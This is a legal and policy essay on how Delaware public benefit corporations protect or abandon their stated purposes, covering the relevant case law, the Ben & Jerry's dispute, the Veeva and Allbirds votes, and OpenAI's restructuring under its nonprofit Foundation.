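A company can instead give the veto to an organisation set up to protect the purpose, often through a single "golden share" with special rights. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, can veto changes to the purpose of OpenAI's PBC. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a share that lets it elect a majority of the board.

A holder whose share carries little claim on profits has little reason to give up the purpose for a higher stock price. But a few trustees then decide whether to keep the purpose, and the protection depends on documents outside the charter. Someone assessing it needs to know who appoints the trustees, who can dismiss them, what their duties are under the trust instrument, and whether the company's stockholders can dissolve the trust.

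#### A right to elect directors

The board must propose every charter amendment, so a class of shares that elects a majority of the directors can stop an exit by choosing people who will not propose the amendment. The board must also approve an ordinary merger, a conversion or a sale of the business, so the same right covers those routes without special wording.

However, these directors owe their duties to the company and all its stockholders, not just to the class that chose them, and they may conclude in good faith that the company should drop its purpose. A parent that owns at least 90% of each class entitled to vote on a merger can also absorb the company without its board's approval, under § 253 if the parent is a corporation and § 267 if it is another kind of entity. A share that votes only in board elections would not stop this.

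#### A stockholder agreement

Section 122(18) allows a corporation to contract with current or prospective stockholders not to take a particular action, or not to take it without a named person's consent. The legislature added the provision in 2024 after a Court of Chancery ruling cast doubt on such contracts. A fund could therefore require, as a condition of investing, that the company promise not to propose dropping its benefit purpose without the fund's consent. The contract cannot contradict the charter or contain a term that Delaware law would forbid in a charter.

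The board can sign this agreement without a stockholder vote, which makes it the quickest of these tools to set up. It is also the easiest to undo, because the fund and the board can cancel it between themselves. At a private company, the other stockholders may not know it existed. If the company breaks the agreement, the fund has to sue to enforce it.

### How a merger can bypass the protection

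Delaware courts apply a doctrine called independent legal significance. If a company follows the rules of one section of the DGCL, a court will not invalidate the result because another section would have made it harder to reach. Mergers and charter amendments fall under separate sections, so a clause that restricts amendments does not automatically restrict mergers.

The leading case on how to draft around this problem is the Delaware Supreme Court's *Elliott Associates, LP v. Avatex Corp* (1998). Avatex created a subsidiary called Xetava and planned to merge into it. Avatex's preferred stockholders would have received about 73% of Xetava's common stock but lost their special rights under Avatex's charter. The charter required two-thirds of one series of preferred stock to approve any harmful "amendment, alteration or repeal, whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". Avatex argued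 that the harm would come from the exchange of shares, not from a change to the charter.

The court disagreed. Avatex would cease to exist and its charter would no longer have legal effect. This amounted to a repeal by merger, so the series had a vote. The court made clear that this result depended on the clause's words about mergers. Another series of Avatex preferred stock had no such right because its clause lacked those words.

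Four years later, investors who had left those words out lost *Benchmark Capital Partners IV, L.P. v. Vague* (2002) in the Delaware Court of Chancery. Benchmark, a venture capital firm, had invested $25 million in Juniper, a credit card company. The Canadian bank CIBC later invested $145 million and took control. When Juniper needed another $50 million, only CIBC would provide it, in return for stock that ranked ahead of Benchmark's.

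Juniper's charter required the earlier investors' consent before it created senior stock or materially harmed their rights. Juniper considered amending the charter but realised that those investors could block an amendment, so it decided to merge with a subsidiary formed for the purpose and adopt a new charter in the merger. The plan cut the earlier investors' stake from about 29% to 7% and their liquidation preference from about $115 million to $15 million.

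The court refused to stop the merger, because neither clause mentioned mergers. Elsewhere, the charter gave the investors a vote on mergers, except those involving wholly owned subsidiaries. The ruling was preliminary, but the Delaware Supreme Court later affirmed it. Business Law Today describes investors who lose their protections this way as "Benchmarked".

Supermajority clauses can fail for the same reason, as the Delaware Court of Chancery's decision in *Gunderson v. The Trade Desk, Inc.* (2024) shows. The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, wanted to convert into a Nevada corporation. Its charter required a two-thirds vote to "amend or repeal" certain articles, and the Nevada charter would be inconsistent with some of them. The chief executive controlled about 49% of the votes, so the conversion was almost certain to get a majority but might not get two-thirds. The court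 held that a majority was enough because the clause covered only charter amendments. Section 266(k), which extends older restrictions on mergers to conversions, did not change the result because the clause did not restrict mergers either.

The judges' main reason is predictability. Lawyers have had decades of guidance on which words to use, and if courts looked past the form of a transaction, every company would be less sure which votes it needed. This is a fair argument for sophisticated investors with specialist lawyers, but it is less reassuring for employees or donors who read that changing the purpose takes 80% of the votes and reasonably believe it.

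None of these cases concerned a PBC, but general corporate law also governs PBC mergers, so their reasoning should apply to PBCs. Suppose the school-meals company's 80% clause covers only amendments. The founder, with 51% of the votes and a cooperative board, could avoid the clause by merging the company into a new shell company whose charter doesn't mention schools.

A better clause would cover any change to the purpose "by amendment, merger, consolidation, conversion or otherwise". The word "merger" has to appear because, in an earlier case that *Gunderson* discusses, the court held that "by amendment … or otherwise" did not include mergers.

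Even the better clause leaves two routes open:

- **Sale of assets.** The company's charter stays the same when it sells the business, so there is no change of purpose to vote on.
- **Cash buyout.** A buyer can leave the purpose in place during the merger and delete it afterwards, when it owns all the stock and can meet any supermajority requirement.

A share held by a trust may not survive a cash buyout. The *Avatex* plaintiffs accepted that their clause would give them no vote on a merger that paid them in cash. A trust that wants to keep its veto therefore needs the right to approve any merger or major sale, a much larger power that investors will be more reluctant to grant.

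### When the holder of the veto gives way

A well-drafted veto works only if its holder is willing to use it. Juniper predicted that without CIBC's money it would face liquidation and the earlier investors would receive almost nothing. A trust holding a veto could be in the same position if the only available investor insisted that a PBC drop its purpose. The trust might reasonably consent in order to prevent the company from failing.

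Some charters let another party waive the protection. Juniper's charter allowed CIBC to waive several of the earlier investors' rights, unless the waiver would diminish their financial or economic rights. An exception like that would not protect a benefit purpose, because the purpose is not a financial right of the class.

The company or its owner may also replace the people who hold the veto, or buy them out. The long dispute at Ben & Jerry's shows how an owner can bypass guardians it supposedly cannot remove.

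### The Ben & Jerry's dispute

*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) uses Ben & Jerry's as a warning about "self-appointed mission guardians", people who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. Fried, a Harvard law professor, discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. Ben & Jerry's is a Vermont corporation and its arrangement did not rely on Delaware's PBC law, but it raises the same question about who should control a company's purpose.

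When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an 11-member board on which it chose only two directors. Independent directors held the other nine seats and elected their own successors, and only a majority of them could have one removed. The board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. Unilever controlled finances and operations and appointed the chief executive.

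The two sides kept their disagreements private for about twenty years. By the board's account, it persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. In July 2021, the board decided to end sales in the Israeli-occupied territories. The company announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract when it expired at the end of 2022. According to Fried and Reiter, Israeli law prevented the licensee from refusing to sell in the territories while selling elsewhere in Israel. The chief executive added that the brand would stay in Israel under a different arrangement, and the board publicly objected.

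At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and the licensee sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled by giving the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under Hebrew and Arabic names. The board sued Unilever, settled, and sued again in 2024.

In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. The new owner changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to impose a nine-year term limit, which disqualified the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other independent directors. The rest resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. The former directors are challenging these changes in court.

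Fried and Reiter call the outcome "double trouble" because the guardians harmed investors and the sales they had tried to end became permanent. The second point is persuasive, but the size of the harm to investors is less certain. Fried and Reiter link the dispute to a fall of almost $10 billion in Unilever's market value, but they also note that the company reported disappointing results at about the same time. The headline of the news article they cite gives rising commodity prices as the cause.

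The paper also argues that the boycott fell outside the company's historical mission, which it says focused on matters like sustainability and philanthropy. Yet the mission statement it quotes also refers to eliminating injustice in "international communities". A purpose that broad lets guardians take positions the buyer never expected.

The case is also evidence that this kind of protection can fail. Unilever bypassed the board's control of the brand by transferring the Israeli business, and Magnum bypassed the board's control of appointments by changing the bylaws. Fried and Reiter reply that the legality of the bylaw changes is disputed, and that for more than four years everyone behaved as though Unilever could not remove the directors.

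### Should investors be able to remove a guardian?

Critics usually expect guardians to do too little, because the company needs investors' money. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may also do too much, because investors cannot dismiss them and a company cannot easily reward them for benefiting society when that goal is so open-ended. The paper's other example of failure is OpenAI, whose nonprofit directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 and reinstated him within days.

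A supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders can remove its guardians, a power the paper calls a "kill switch". Fried and Reiter think this limits the damage that guardians can do. They also predict that few companies will choose guardians whom investors cannot remove. Fried said in an interview for *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) that guardians could still push a company in a certain direction, but not too far. He expected them to "back off" if investors strongly opposed a plan.

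This is also the best argument against the kill switch. A guardian is most useful when the mission requires a sacrifice investors do not want to make. The larger the sacrifice, the easier it is to assemble a supermajority for removal, and guardians who foresee that vote may give way before anyone calls it. The company would then make only small sacrifices for its mission. Fried and Reiter accept part of this argument, writing that the kill switch reduces the guardians' power to achieve their mission and makes them more likely to do too little.

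The disagreement is largely about whether it is worse for a guardian to intervene too readily or too little. At an ice cream company, intervening too readily can cost investors a great deal of money, while intervening too little does limited harm to anyone else. The balance could be very different at a company whose product might endanger the public. Fried and Reiter recognise this difference, but doubt that guardians at one or two AI companies would help much, because competitors would take the opportunities those companies gave up. That objection is good when the danger comes from the whole industry, but weaker when a guardian could stop its own company from releasing something harmful that no competitor has.

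The evidence cannot settle the question. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies with such guardians: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Two crises among three companies are a reason for caution, but three companies are too few for a reliable failure rate, and the paper does not measure how often ordinary boards cause comparable crises. Anthropic's kill switch is untested. Fried told Gioino that someone might copy the structure if it worked for 10 or 15 years.

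The argument also applies less to a veto over changes to a PBC's purpose. Ben & Jerry's directors could intervene in how the company used its brand, and OpenAI's directors could dismiss its chief executive. A trust that can only refuse a charter change, merger or sale could do neither, though it could still block a financing or takeover that investors badly wanted. A company worried about overreach could therefore give the trust fewer powers instead of letting investors remove the trust.

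## Which companies have adopted and left the status

Delaware does not publish a count of its PBCs, so the total is uncertain, and private companies can drop the status without the public noticing. About 20 PBCs had been publicly traded by the end of 2023, and few of their charters required more than a majority vote to drop the status. The software company Veeva became a PBC in 2021 with the support of 99% of the shareholders who voted. The shoe company Allbirds dropped the status in June 2026, when holders of about 85% of its votes agreed to delete its environmental purpose.

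### How many there are

Delaware's *Division of Corporations 2025 Annual Report* does not count PBCs separately from other corporations. *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law* (2026), a survey by the Grunin Center at New York University's law school, confirmed close to 7,000 benefit corporations from public data in 13 jurisdictions, including more than 3,000 in Colorado and more than 2,000 in New York. The researchers found individual PBCs in Delaware but no public list, although they expect the state to be one of the main hubs for benefit corporations.

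The figure of 7,000 is too low because it leaves out Delaware and 15 other states where the researchers found benefit companies but no full list. But it also includes companies that may no longer be active. Only about 1,000 of the 3,000 benefit companies on Colorado's register were in good standing in April 2026.

Earlier totals are also hard to use. Dammann (2024), in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, cites the last government data, which showed at least 2,144 public benefit corporations nationwide in April 2015. Ellen Berrey found that founders had formed 7,704 between 2010 and 2018, but that count includes companies that have since closed or changed status. For Delaware alone, *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations 90 Days Out* counted 55 companies that adopted the form in its first three months.

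Listed companies are much easier to count, because they file their charters with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Dammann, a law professor at the University of Texas, searched those filings for every PBC that had been publicly traded by the end of 2023. He found 19, all incorporated in Delaware, though his year-by-year table adds up to 20. He excluded one shell company that had not yet bought a business. The first was Laureate Education in February 2017. Ten joined in 2021, during a boom in new listings, and only one joined in 2023. Weil's count of about two dozen, which includes companies preparing to list, suggests that growth has stayed slow.

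### Who invests in them

Delaware's Secretary of State gave Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon a list of the state's PBCs for their study *The Future or Fancy?* (2021). They checked each company for outside investment, mainly using PitchBook, a database of private funding. Between 2013 and 2019, 295 of the companies raised a total of more than $2.5 billion in 707 funding rounds. The study excluded Laureate because it alone had raised several billion dollars, which would have outweighed the rest.

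Annual investment in PBCs rose from $139 million in 2014 to $871 million in 2019. Ten companies received more than half of the total, led by the insurer Lemonade with $480 million. From 2014 to 2018, PBCs raised an average of about $330 million a year, a tiny part of the $80 billion average for all American venture capital investment.

Most of this money did not depend on charitable motives. Dorff and colleagues could identify the investors in about half of the rounds, and traditional venture capital firms were the largest group. These firms invested when dropping the status required a two-thirds vote, although the study cannot show how much more they would have invested if leaving had been easier. PBCs raised slightly less per round than comparable conventional companies, which might reflect wariness about the form.

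Companies that sold to consumers raised an average of about $13.7 million each, and the others about $6.6 million. Dorff and colleagues offer two explanations. Consumers may prefer companies with a social purpose, so that the status pays for itself, or investors may expect a PBC to gain the goodwill and then behave like any other company, which they call "purpose washing". The data cannot distinguish between these explanations, but in either case investors would have little reason to want the status removed.

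### What the charters promise

Fisch and Davidoff Solomon (2020), in *The "Value" of a Public Benefit Corporation*, read the purpose clauses of 13 Delaware PBCs: the three then listed and the ten that had raised the most venture capital. They found most of the clauses too vague to enforce or even to check. Lemonade's purpose is to use technology and social impact "to be the world's most loved insurance company", and they ask who is supposed to love it. Vital Farms, a food company, promises among other things to bring joy to its customers. Ripple Foods, which makes a milk alternative, promises a positive impact on society and the environment, measured against an outside standard. This clause is more demanding, but it does not settle whether Ripple could use packaging that is worse for the environment to make its product safer.

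They considered only one of the 13 purposes measurable. It belonged to MPower, the student lender from the *Drakes Landing* case, whose charter commits it to lending to students from low-income backgrounds. The stockholders who sued MPower did not rely on that purpose, so even that purpose has not been tested in court.

The sample is only thirteen charters, and Fisch and Davidoff Solomon say it may not be representative. But their finding bears on how often companies leave, because a company whose purpose is to be loved can change almost anything about its business without amending its charter. It therefore has little to gain from a public vote on dropping the purpose.

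Fisch and Davidoff Solomon want PBCs to adopt purposes that outsiders can measure. They also suggest that courts treat a return to conventional status somewhat like a sale of control. The board would then have to decide that leaving was in the company's best interests, which for a PBC include its social purpose. A court could review that decision.

Dammann asked whether listed PBCs had used their charters to make the status harder to remove. He compared 17 of the 19 listed PBCs with 340 conventional Delaware corporations of similar size that had been listed for the same length of time. He had no financial data for the other two but included them when he looked at PBCs alone.

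| Feature | Listed PBCs, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Supermajority vote to change the status or purpose | 4 |
| Common stock with unequal votes ("dual-class" shares) | 9 |
| At least one of these two | 11 |
| Terms that make it easier for stockholders to sue over the purpose | 0 |
| B Lab certification, directly or through a subsidiary | 12 |

Of the 15 charters that left changes to the benefit purpose to the default majority vote, 13 required a larger vote to change something else, so their drafters knew how to write a supermajority clause. The PBCs shielded their directors from stockholder pressure about as much as the conventional companies did. On a six-point scale covering terms such as staggered elections, the PBCs averaged 5.06 and the conventional companies 5.00.

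Dammann thinks inexperience may explain some of this. Most of the law firms that took these companies public had done so for only one PBC, and companies with more experienced lawyers were more likely to have protective terms. That is plausible, but founders who want strong protection may also be more likely to seek experienced firms. Other founders may not have wanted to bind themselves, or may have expected investors to object.

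He concludes that legislators should wait before tightening the rules, because 16 of the 19 companies had a protective vote, dual-class shares or certification. This test is generous because, as he acknowledges, dual-class shares protect a purpose only while the people who hold the extra votes support it, and certification describes what a company has done so far. Only four companies met the strictest test, a charter term that makes the purpose itself harder to remove.

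### Veeva's conversion in 2021

Veeva, which sells software to drug companies, was the first listed company to seek the status under the lower voting threshold. Its board formed a committee to study the idea in September 2020, two months after the required vote fell from two-thirds to a majority. Stockholders approved the change on January 13, 2021, and it took effect on February 1.

Veeva (2021) reported that 99% of "voting shareholders", including the vast majority of its largest shareholders, supported its conversion to a PBC. The company said the change would align its charter with its long-term view and its commitment to customers and employees as well as shareholders. Cooley PubCo (2021), a law firm's blog, called the vote overwhelming and asked whether investors in listed companies liked PBCs more than people had assumed.

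The announced 99% is a share of the votes cast, but both the new majority rule and the old two-thirds rule count every outstanding vote, so the figure alone does not show whether Veeva needed the new rule. If 99% of the votes cast were in favour, the majority rule would have required turnout of about 51%, and the two-thirds rule just over 67%. Veeva probably met the two-thirds rule too, since nearly all of its largest holders were in support.

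The amendments may still have encouraged Veeva to try. The risk that a popular proposal will fail through low turnout can deter a board from making it, and the lower threshold reduced that risk. But few listed companies followed. Dammann found only three that were already publicly traded when they adopted the status, and in one of those cases the listed company became the subsidiary of a new PBC. The voting threshold was evidently not the main obstacle for other listed companies.

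### Allbirds' exit in 2026

Allbirds, which made wool shoes, was one of the best-known PBCs. Its charter named environmental conservation as its public benefit. It had raised about $78 million from private investors by 2019. By 2026 it was losing money on shoes, and on March 29 it agreed to sell its brand and footwear business to a company called Allbirds IP LLC.

Allbirds planned to stay listed under a new name, buy AI chips and lease them to other companies. It arranged to borrow up to $50 million for this by selling notes that lenders could convert into stock. In its *Preliminary Proxy Statement* (2026), the company proposed deleting its environmental purpose because the sale agreement barred it from competing in its old footwear business and the new business would be "less focused on the public benefit of environmental conservation". Deleting the only benefit in its charter would also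 end its PBC status.

Allbirds' board approved the plan unanimously and put four proposals to a special meeting on June 3, including the asset sale and the charter amendment. The sale needed a majority of the outstanding votes, but the amendment needed two-thirds, so Allbirds was probably one of the four companies in Dammann's study with a protective clause. None of the proposals depended on the others, so stockholders could have approved the sale and rejected the amendment. The company would then have sold its shoe business and leased out computer chips while keeping environmental conservation as its stated purpose.

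According to Allbirds' *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), the amendment received 26,898,660 votes in favour and 28,038 against, with 8,315 abstentions. Roughly 85% of the company's about 31.6 million outstanding votes supported the change, so it would also have passed under Delaware's old two-thirds rule.

Allbirds had 6,220,796 Class A shares with one vote each and 2,540,381 Class B shares with ten votes each. The Class B holders owned 29% of the stock but had 80% of the votes, so they could meet the charter's two-thirds requirement and pass the amendment even if every Class A holder voted against it. Allbirds had both of the charter terms that Dammann counts as commitments to a purpose, but they could not protect that purpose once the Class B holders agreed to the change.

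The company also started its new business before the vote. According to the proxy statement, it had already made a first purchase of chips and leased them out under a three-year lease worth about $2.75 million. The balancing requirement still applied then, but a court would probably have accepted an informed decision to find a new business when the old one was losing money.

Allbirds is a poor guide to what would happen at a thriving company. Its stockholders did not have to choose between making the shoes greener and making them more profitable, because the company was parting with its shoe business either way. The harder test would be a proposal at a successful company to drop a purpose that was costing it money.

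### Exits that leave little trace

A listed company that wants to drop its public benefit purpose by charter amendment normally has to explain the proposal to its stockholders and report the vote. A private company files a certificate with the state but does not have to tell the public, so people can find the filing only if they know which company to look up. A researcher could find more exits by comparing Delaware's lists of PBCs from two different years, although some of the companies missing from the later list would have closed or merged.

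The best-known private example comes from outside Delaware. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reportedly began as a Nevada benefit corporation and had dropped that status by 2024. The case shows that a prominent AI developer can give up the status within a few years of its founding, but it is not evidence of how well Delaware's rules work, because xAI's exit was governed by Nevada's own benefit corporation law, in force since 2014. Outsiders had little chance of following such companies through the companies' own reports. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon cite a 2016 finding that only one of 697 Nevada benefit corporations had posted its required benefit report on its website.

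Exits from PBC status are harder to trace after an acquisition. Three of the listed PBCs in Dammann's table had ended their federal securities registration by the end of 2023. Companies do this for various reasons, including being taken private by a buyer, and a company taken private may remain a PBC. If the buyer later removes the public benefit purpose from the charter, there is no public shareholder vote to show the change.

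Investors can also stop a company from adopting the status. Etsy, the online craft marketplace, went public in 2015 with B Lab certification and a plan to become a PBC. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon report that it then lost money, came under pressure from an activist investor, replaced its chief executive and dismissed 8% of its staff. Etsy gave up both the certification and the plan. It does not count as an exit because it never had the status, but the result for its investors was much the same.

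For these reasons, a short list of known exits is weak evidence that PBCs are committed to their purposes. The list would also be short if the status placed little burden on companies. Dammann found no statistically significant difference between listed PBCs and similar conventional companies on most financial measures, although the PBCs paid lower dividends and had less debt. With only 17 companies to compare, he could easily have missed a real disadvantage. But directors with a purpose as loose as Lemonade's have little reason to ask stockholders to remove it.

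## OpenAI as a public benefit corporation

OpenAI's benefit purpose is much harder to remove than it would be under Delaware's default rules. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints all of the company's directors and must consent to any amendment of the purpose. These protections come almost entirely from the company's charter, charity law and agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, rather than from the PBC statute. The California agreement has no end date. But the Foundation can give up its special shares, and nine of its eleven directors also sit on the company's board.

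### How OpenAI became a PBC

Until October 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit parent controlled a limited liability company that ran the business. In 2024, OpenAI proposed turning the business into a PBC that the nonprofit would no longer oversee. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, reviewed the plan, and OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* reports that Delaware approved the charter of OpenAI Group PBC on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the stock, and Microsoft held about 27%.

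### What OpenAI agreed with the states

Jennings set out her conditions in a Statement of No Objection, and Bonta's office signed a memorandum of understanding with the nonprofit. The two documents largely overlap.

#### The purpose

The agreement signed by the California Attorney General (2025) requires the PBC to have the same mission as the nonprofit, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. Article III of the PBC's charter contains this purpose. It is about as broad as Anthropic's, so a stockholder would find it just as hard to prove that directors had neglected it.

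OpenAI removed the word "safely" from its mission statement during the restructuring, according to Gioino. Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor, told her the change was not very consequential, because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to focus on safety and security.

The company must also publish the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles separate from its certificate of incorporation. In the Charter, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and members of two advocacy groups, points out that this promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation.

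#### The Foundation's shares

The Foundation holds a special class of stock, called Class N. As long as it does, its board alone appoints the PBC's directors and can remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to:

- amend the public benefit article of its charter, or its corporate governance guidelines
- agree to a "Deemed Liquidation Event", a term that usually covers a sale of the company, or sell material assets
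- issue more Class N shares
- create other stock that votes in board elections, with an exception for some uses of Class B common stock
- change its charter or bylaws, by merger or otherwise, in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder.

The other stockholders also have some power over the board. According to Not For Private Gain, the charter lets stockholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share has one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% of the stock against a removal, about 90% of the remaining stock must support it. The Foundation would then choose the replacements.

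#### Decisions about safety

On safety and security, the charter requires the PBC's directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests or anything else. If delaying a risky model would cost the company $5 billion, OpenAI's directors may not weigh that loss against the risk to the public, as an ordinary PBC's directors could. On other matters, such as prices or acquisitions, the usual balancing requirement applies. Not For Private Gain criticizes the stricter rule for not expressly covering lobbying, where profit and the mission may also conflict.

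It is unclear whether a PBC's charter can do this. Section 365(a) of the Delaware Code requires directors to balance three sets of interests and makes no exception for charters that provide otherwise, so an investor could argue that OpenAI's rule conflicts with it. The California agreement describes the rule as consistent with § 141(a), which lets a charter change how a board manages a company. This is a reasonable answer, especially since investors can read the charter before they buy, but the question appears untested.

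The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company develops and releases models. It can require safeguards or halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The California agreement also calls for a contract that gives the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the PBC, but he can attend its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

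Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and had caused other delays by asking for more information. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes this testimony as evidence that the committee has used its power. OpenAI has not published the contract or the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority, so outsiders cannot tell which decisions count as matters of safety and security.

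#### Notice and reports

The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the PBC's purpose, a charter amendment that materially reduces the Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. Delaware's conditions require the same notice for the first three, according to Not For Private Gain.

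The company must also report publicly on its progress at least once a year, which the PBC statute does not require.

### What it would take to change the purpose

To drop or rewrite its purpose by charter amendment, OpenAI would have to complete five steps:

1. The PBC's board proposes the amendment.
2. The Foundation notifies both attorneys general and waits at least 21 days.
3. The Foundation's board consents in writing.
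4. Holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock approve.
5. The company files a certificate with the state.

If nobody resisted, and the charter allows stockholders to act by written consent, all of this could take about a month.

The stockholder vote does little to protect the purpose. If each share has one vote, the Foundation and Microsoft together held about 53% of the votes in October 2025, enough to pass an amendment. Without the Foundation's consent right, the other holders could have outvoted it by 74% to 26%. The Foundation's share has probably fallen since then. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) reported an $852 billion valuation in June, at which a 26% stake would be worth about $222 billion. In September, Not For Private Gain put the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion, though the two figures may not be strictly comparable.

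The Foundation's consent is therefore the main obstacle, and how strong an obstacle it is depends on who sits on the Foundation's board. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a website by critics of the company, all but two of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the PBC's board. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety expert who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the agreements' deadline for a second director who isn't on the PBC's board. Six votes are a majority of eleven, so the nine shared directors could propose a change at a PBC board meeting and consent to it at a Foundation board meeting.

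At a PBC board meeting, they may generally balance the mission against investors' returns, but at a Foundation board meeting they must act to further the mission, and an attorney general could sue them if they gave it up to please investors. They might reply that the change served the mission, for instance because OpenAI could not otherwise raise enough money to stay at the front of the field. A court would take that argument seriously if they had examined it properly, which is one reason Not For Private Gain asks whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers.

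The Foundation also has a large financial interest in the company's growth. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) valued its holding at the end of 2025 at about $140.2 billion in stock and $26.8 billion in rights to more stock. Under a warrant, the Foundation gets extra shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could make the safety committee favour speed over caution. The money would go to charitable work and not to the directors, so the temptation differs from an ordinary investor's, but the Foundation may still want to protect the share price if it expects to do good with its wealth.

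The table shows where each barrier comes from.

| Barrier | Source | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|
| The board must propose the change | General corporate law | The PBC's directors |
| A majority of the voting stock must approve | General corporate law | The stockholders |
| The PBC's directors must balance three interests | PBC law | No one, but courts defer to informed and disinterested directors |
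| The Foundation must consent | The PBC's charter, as the agreements require | The Foundation's board |
| The Foundation's directors must serve its mission | Charity law | No one at OpenAI |
| The Foundation must give 21 days' notice | The agreements | The states, together with the Foundation |

Only one barrier comes from PBC law, and it is probably the weakest. If OpenAI Group were a conventional corporation with the same Class N shares and nonprofit parent, its purpose would be nearly as hard to change.

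#### Mergers and conversions

The Foundation's right to protect the purpose, as quoted in the California agreement, applies when the company would "amend any provision of Article III". The clause does not mention mergers, and Delaware courts read such clauses literally. A separate clause covers changes made through a merger, but only those that disproportionately harm the Class N holder. A merger that ended the Foundation's say over the purpose would probably count as that kind of harm.

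It is less clear whether converting the PBC into another kind of entity would require the Foundation's consent. Because OpenAI formed the PBC after August 1, 2022, its charter restricts conversions only if it expressly mentions them, and none of the charter clauses quoted in the agreement does. The Foundation must notify the states before it consents to a change, so a conversion that needed no consent might need no notice either, unless it also involved a change of control.

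The gap may be small in practice, because the PBC's board must approve any merger or conversion and the Foundation can remove directors who try one against its wishes. The gap would matter most if the directors who sit on both boards wanted the change and preferred not to ask for the Foundation's consent.

### The bar on merging the Foundation into the company

Section 363 of the PBC subchapter still prohibits a nonprofit corporation without stock from merging with a PBC. It also prohibits the nonprofit from joining a merger in which the surviving corporation amends its charter to add a benefit purpose, so the parties cannot avoid the rule by creating the PBC in the merger itself.

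In a merger, one corporation usually absorbs another's property, and the other ceases to exist. Assuming the Foundation has no stock, as is normal for a charity, § 363 prevents OpenAI Group from absorbing it along with its Class N shares and safety committee. The two must remain separate corporations as long as OpenAI Group is a PBC and the Foundation is a nonprofit. The rule did not prevent the 2025 restructuring, because OpenAI turned its limited liability company into the PBC and left the nonprofit outside it.

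Section 363 does not require the Foundation to stay in control. The Foundation could sell its ordinary shares or give up its Class N shares without a merger. Those decisions are subject to charity law and the agreements, but the PBC subchapter does not address them.

### How durable the agreements are

Lawrence Cunningham, who runs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that a PBC is "a clear and durable vehicle" for companies with goals beyond shareholder gains. For OpenAI, that durability comes mainly from the Foundation and the states.

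The California agreement took effect when both sides signed it, and either side can end it only with the other's written consent. It does not expire after a set number of years or when OpenAI goes public. The Superior Court in San Francisco settles disputes under it.

Several features make it less permanent than this suggests:

- **The Foundation can give up control.** The appointment and consent rights last only while it holds Class N stock, and its own board decides whether to keep that stock. The notice rule would probably apply, because giving up the stock would change who controls the company.
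- **The states get notice, not an express veto.** The attorney general may hire experts at the Foundation's expense, and the agreement refers to "making the determination", but it does not say that the Foundation must obey one. To stop a change, the state would probably have to persuade a judge that the Foundation was breaching its duties or the agreement.
- **The parties can renegotiate.** An attorney general could agree to looser terms without a court's approval or a public hearing, as far as the agreement itself is concerned. Both attorneys general hold elected office, so the person who decides may not be the one who negotiated the terms.
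- **The company is not a party.** California's agreement is with the nonprofit. If the PBC breaks a term, the state's most direct remedy is against the Foundation for failing to use its control.

The agreement also leaves California free to act later. Bonta relied on OpenAI's own information when he decided not to object, and he reserved all his rights. If that information turned out to be wrong, the agreement would not prevent a challenge.

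Charity law is the most durable part of the structure because OpenAI cannot waive it. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, and California supervises charities that hold assets in the state, even if they incorporated elsewhere. Both states would keep these powers after the agreements ended, but the powers would cover much less of the business if the Foundation no longer controlled it.

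### State oversight as an extra enforcer

Under the PBC statute, only stockholders above the ownership threshold can sue over the balancing requirement. The Foundation owns more than enough stock to sue the PBC's directors, but most of those directors also sit on the Foundation's board. Oversight by the attorneys general is valuable because they sit on neither board and do not depend on the share price.

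*Not For Private Gain* argues that the states could step in if the Foundation appointed PBC directors who undermined the mission, or if its safety committee let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons. It also argues that the states may watch OpenAI more closely than they did before the restructuring, even though the nonprofit now controls less of the business. The states have specific promises to check, and senior managers of the PBC must be available to meet California officials every quarter.

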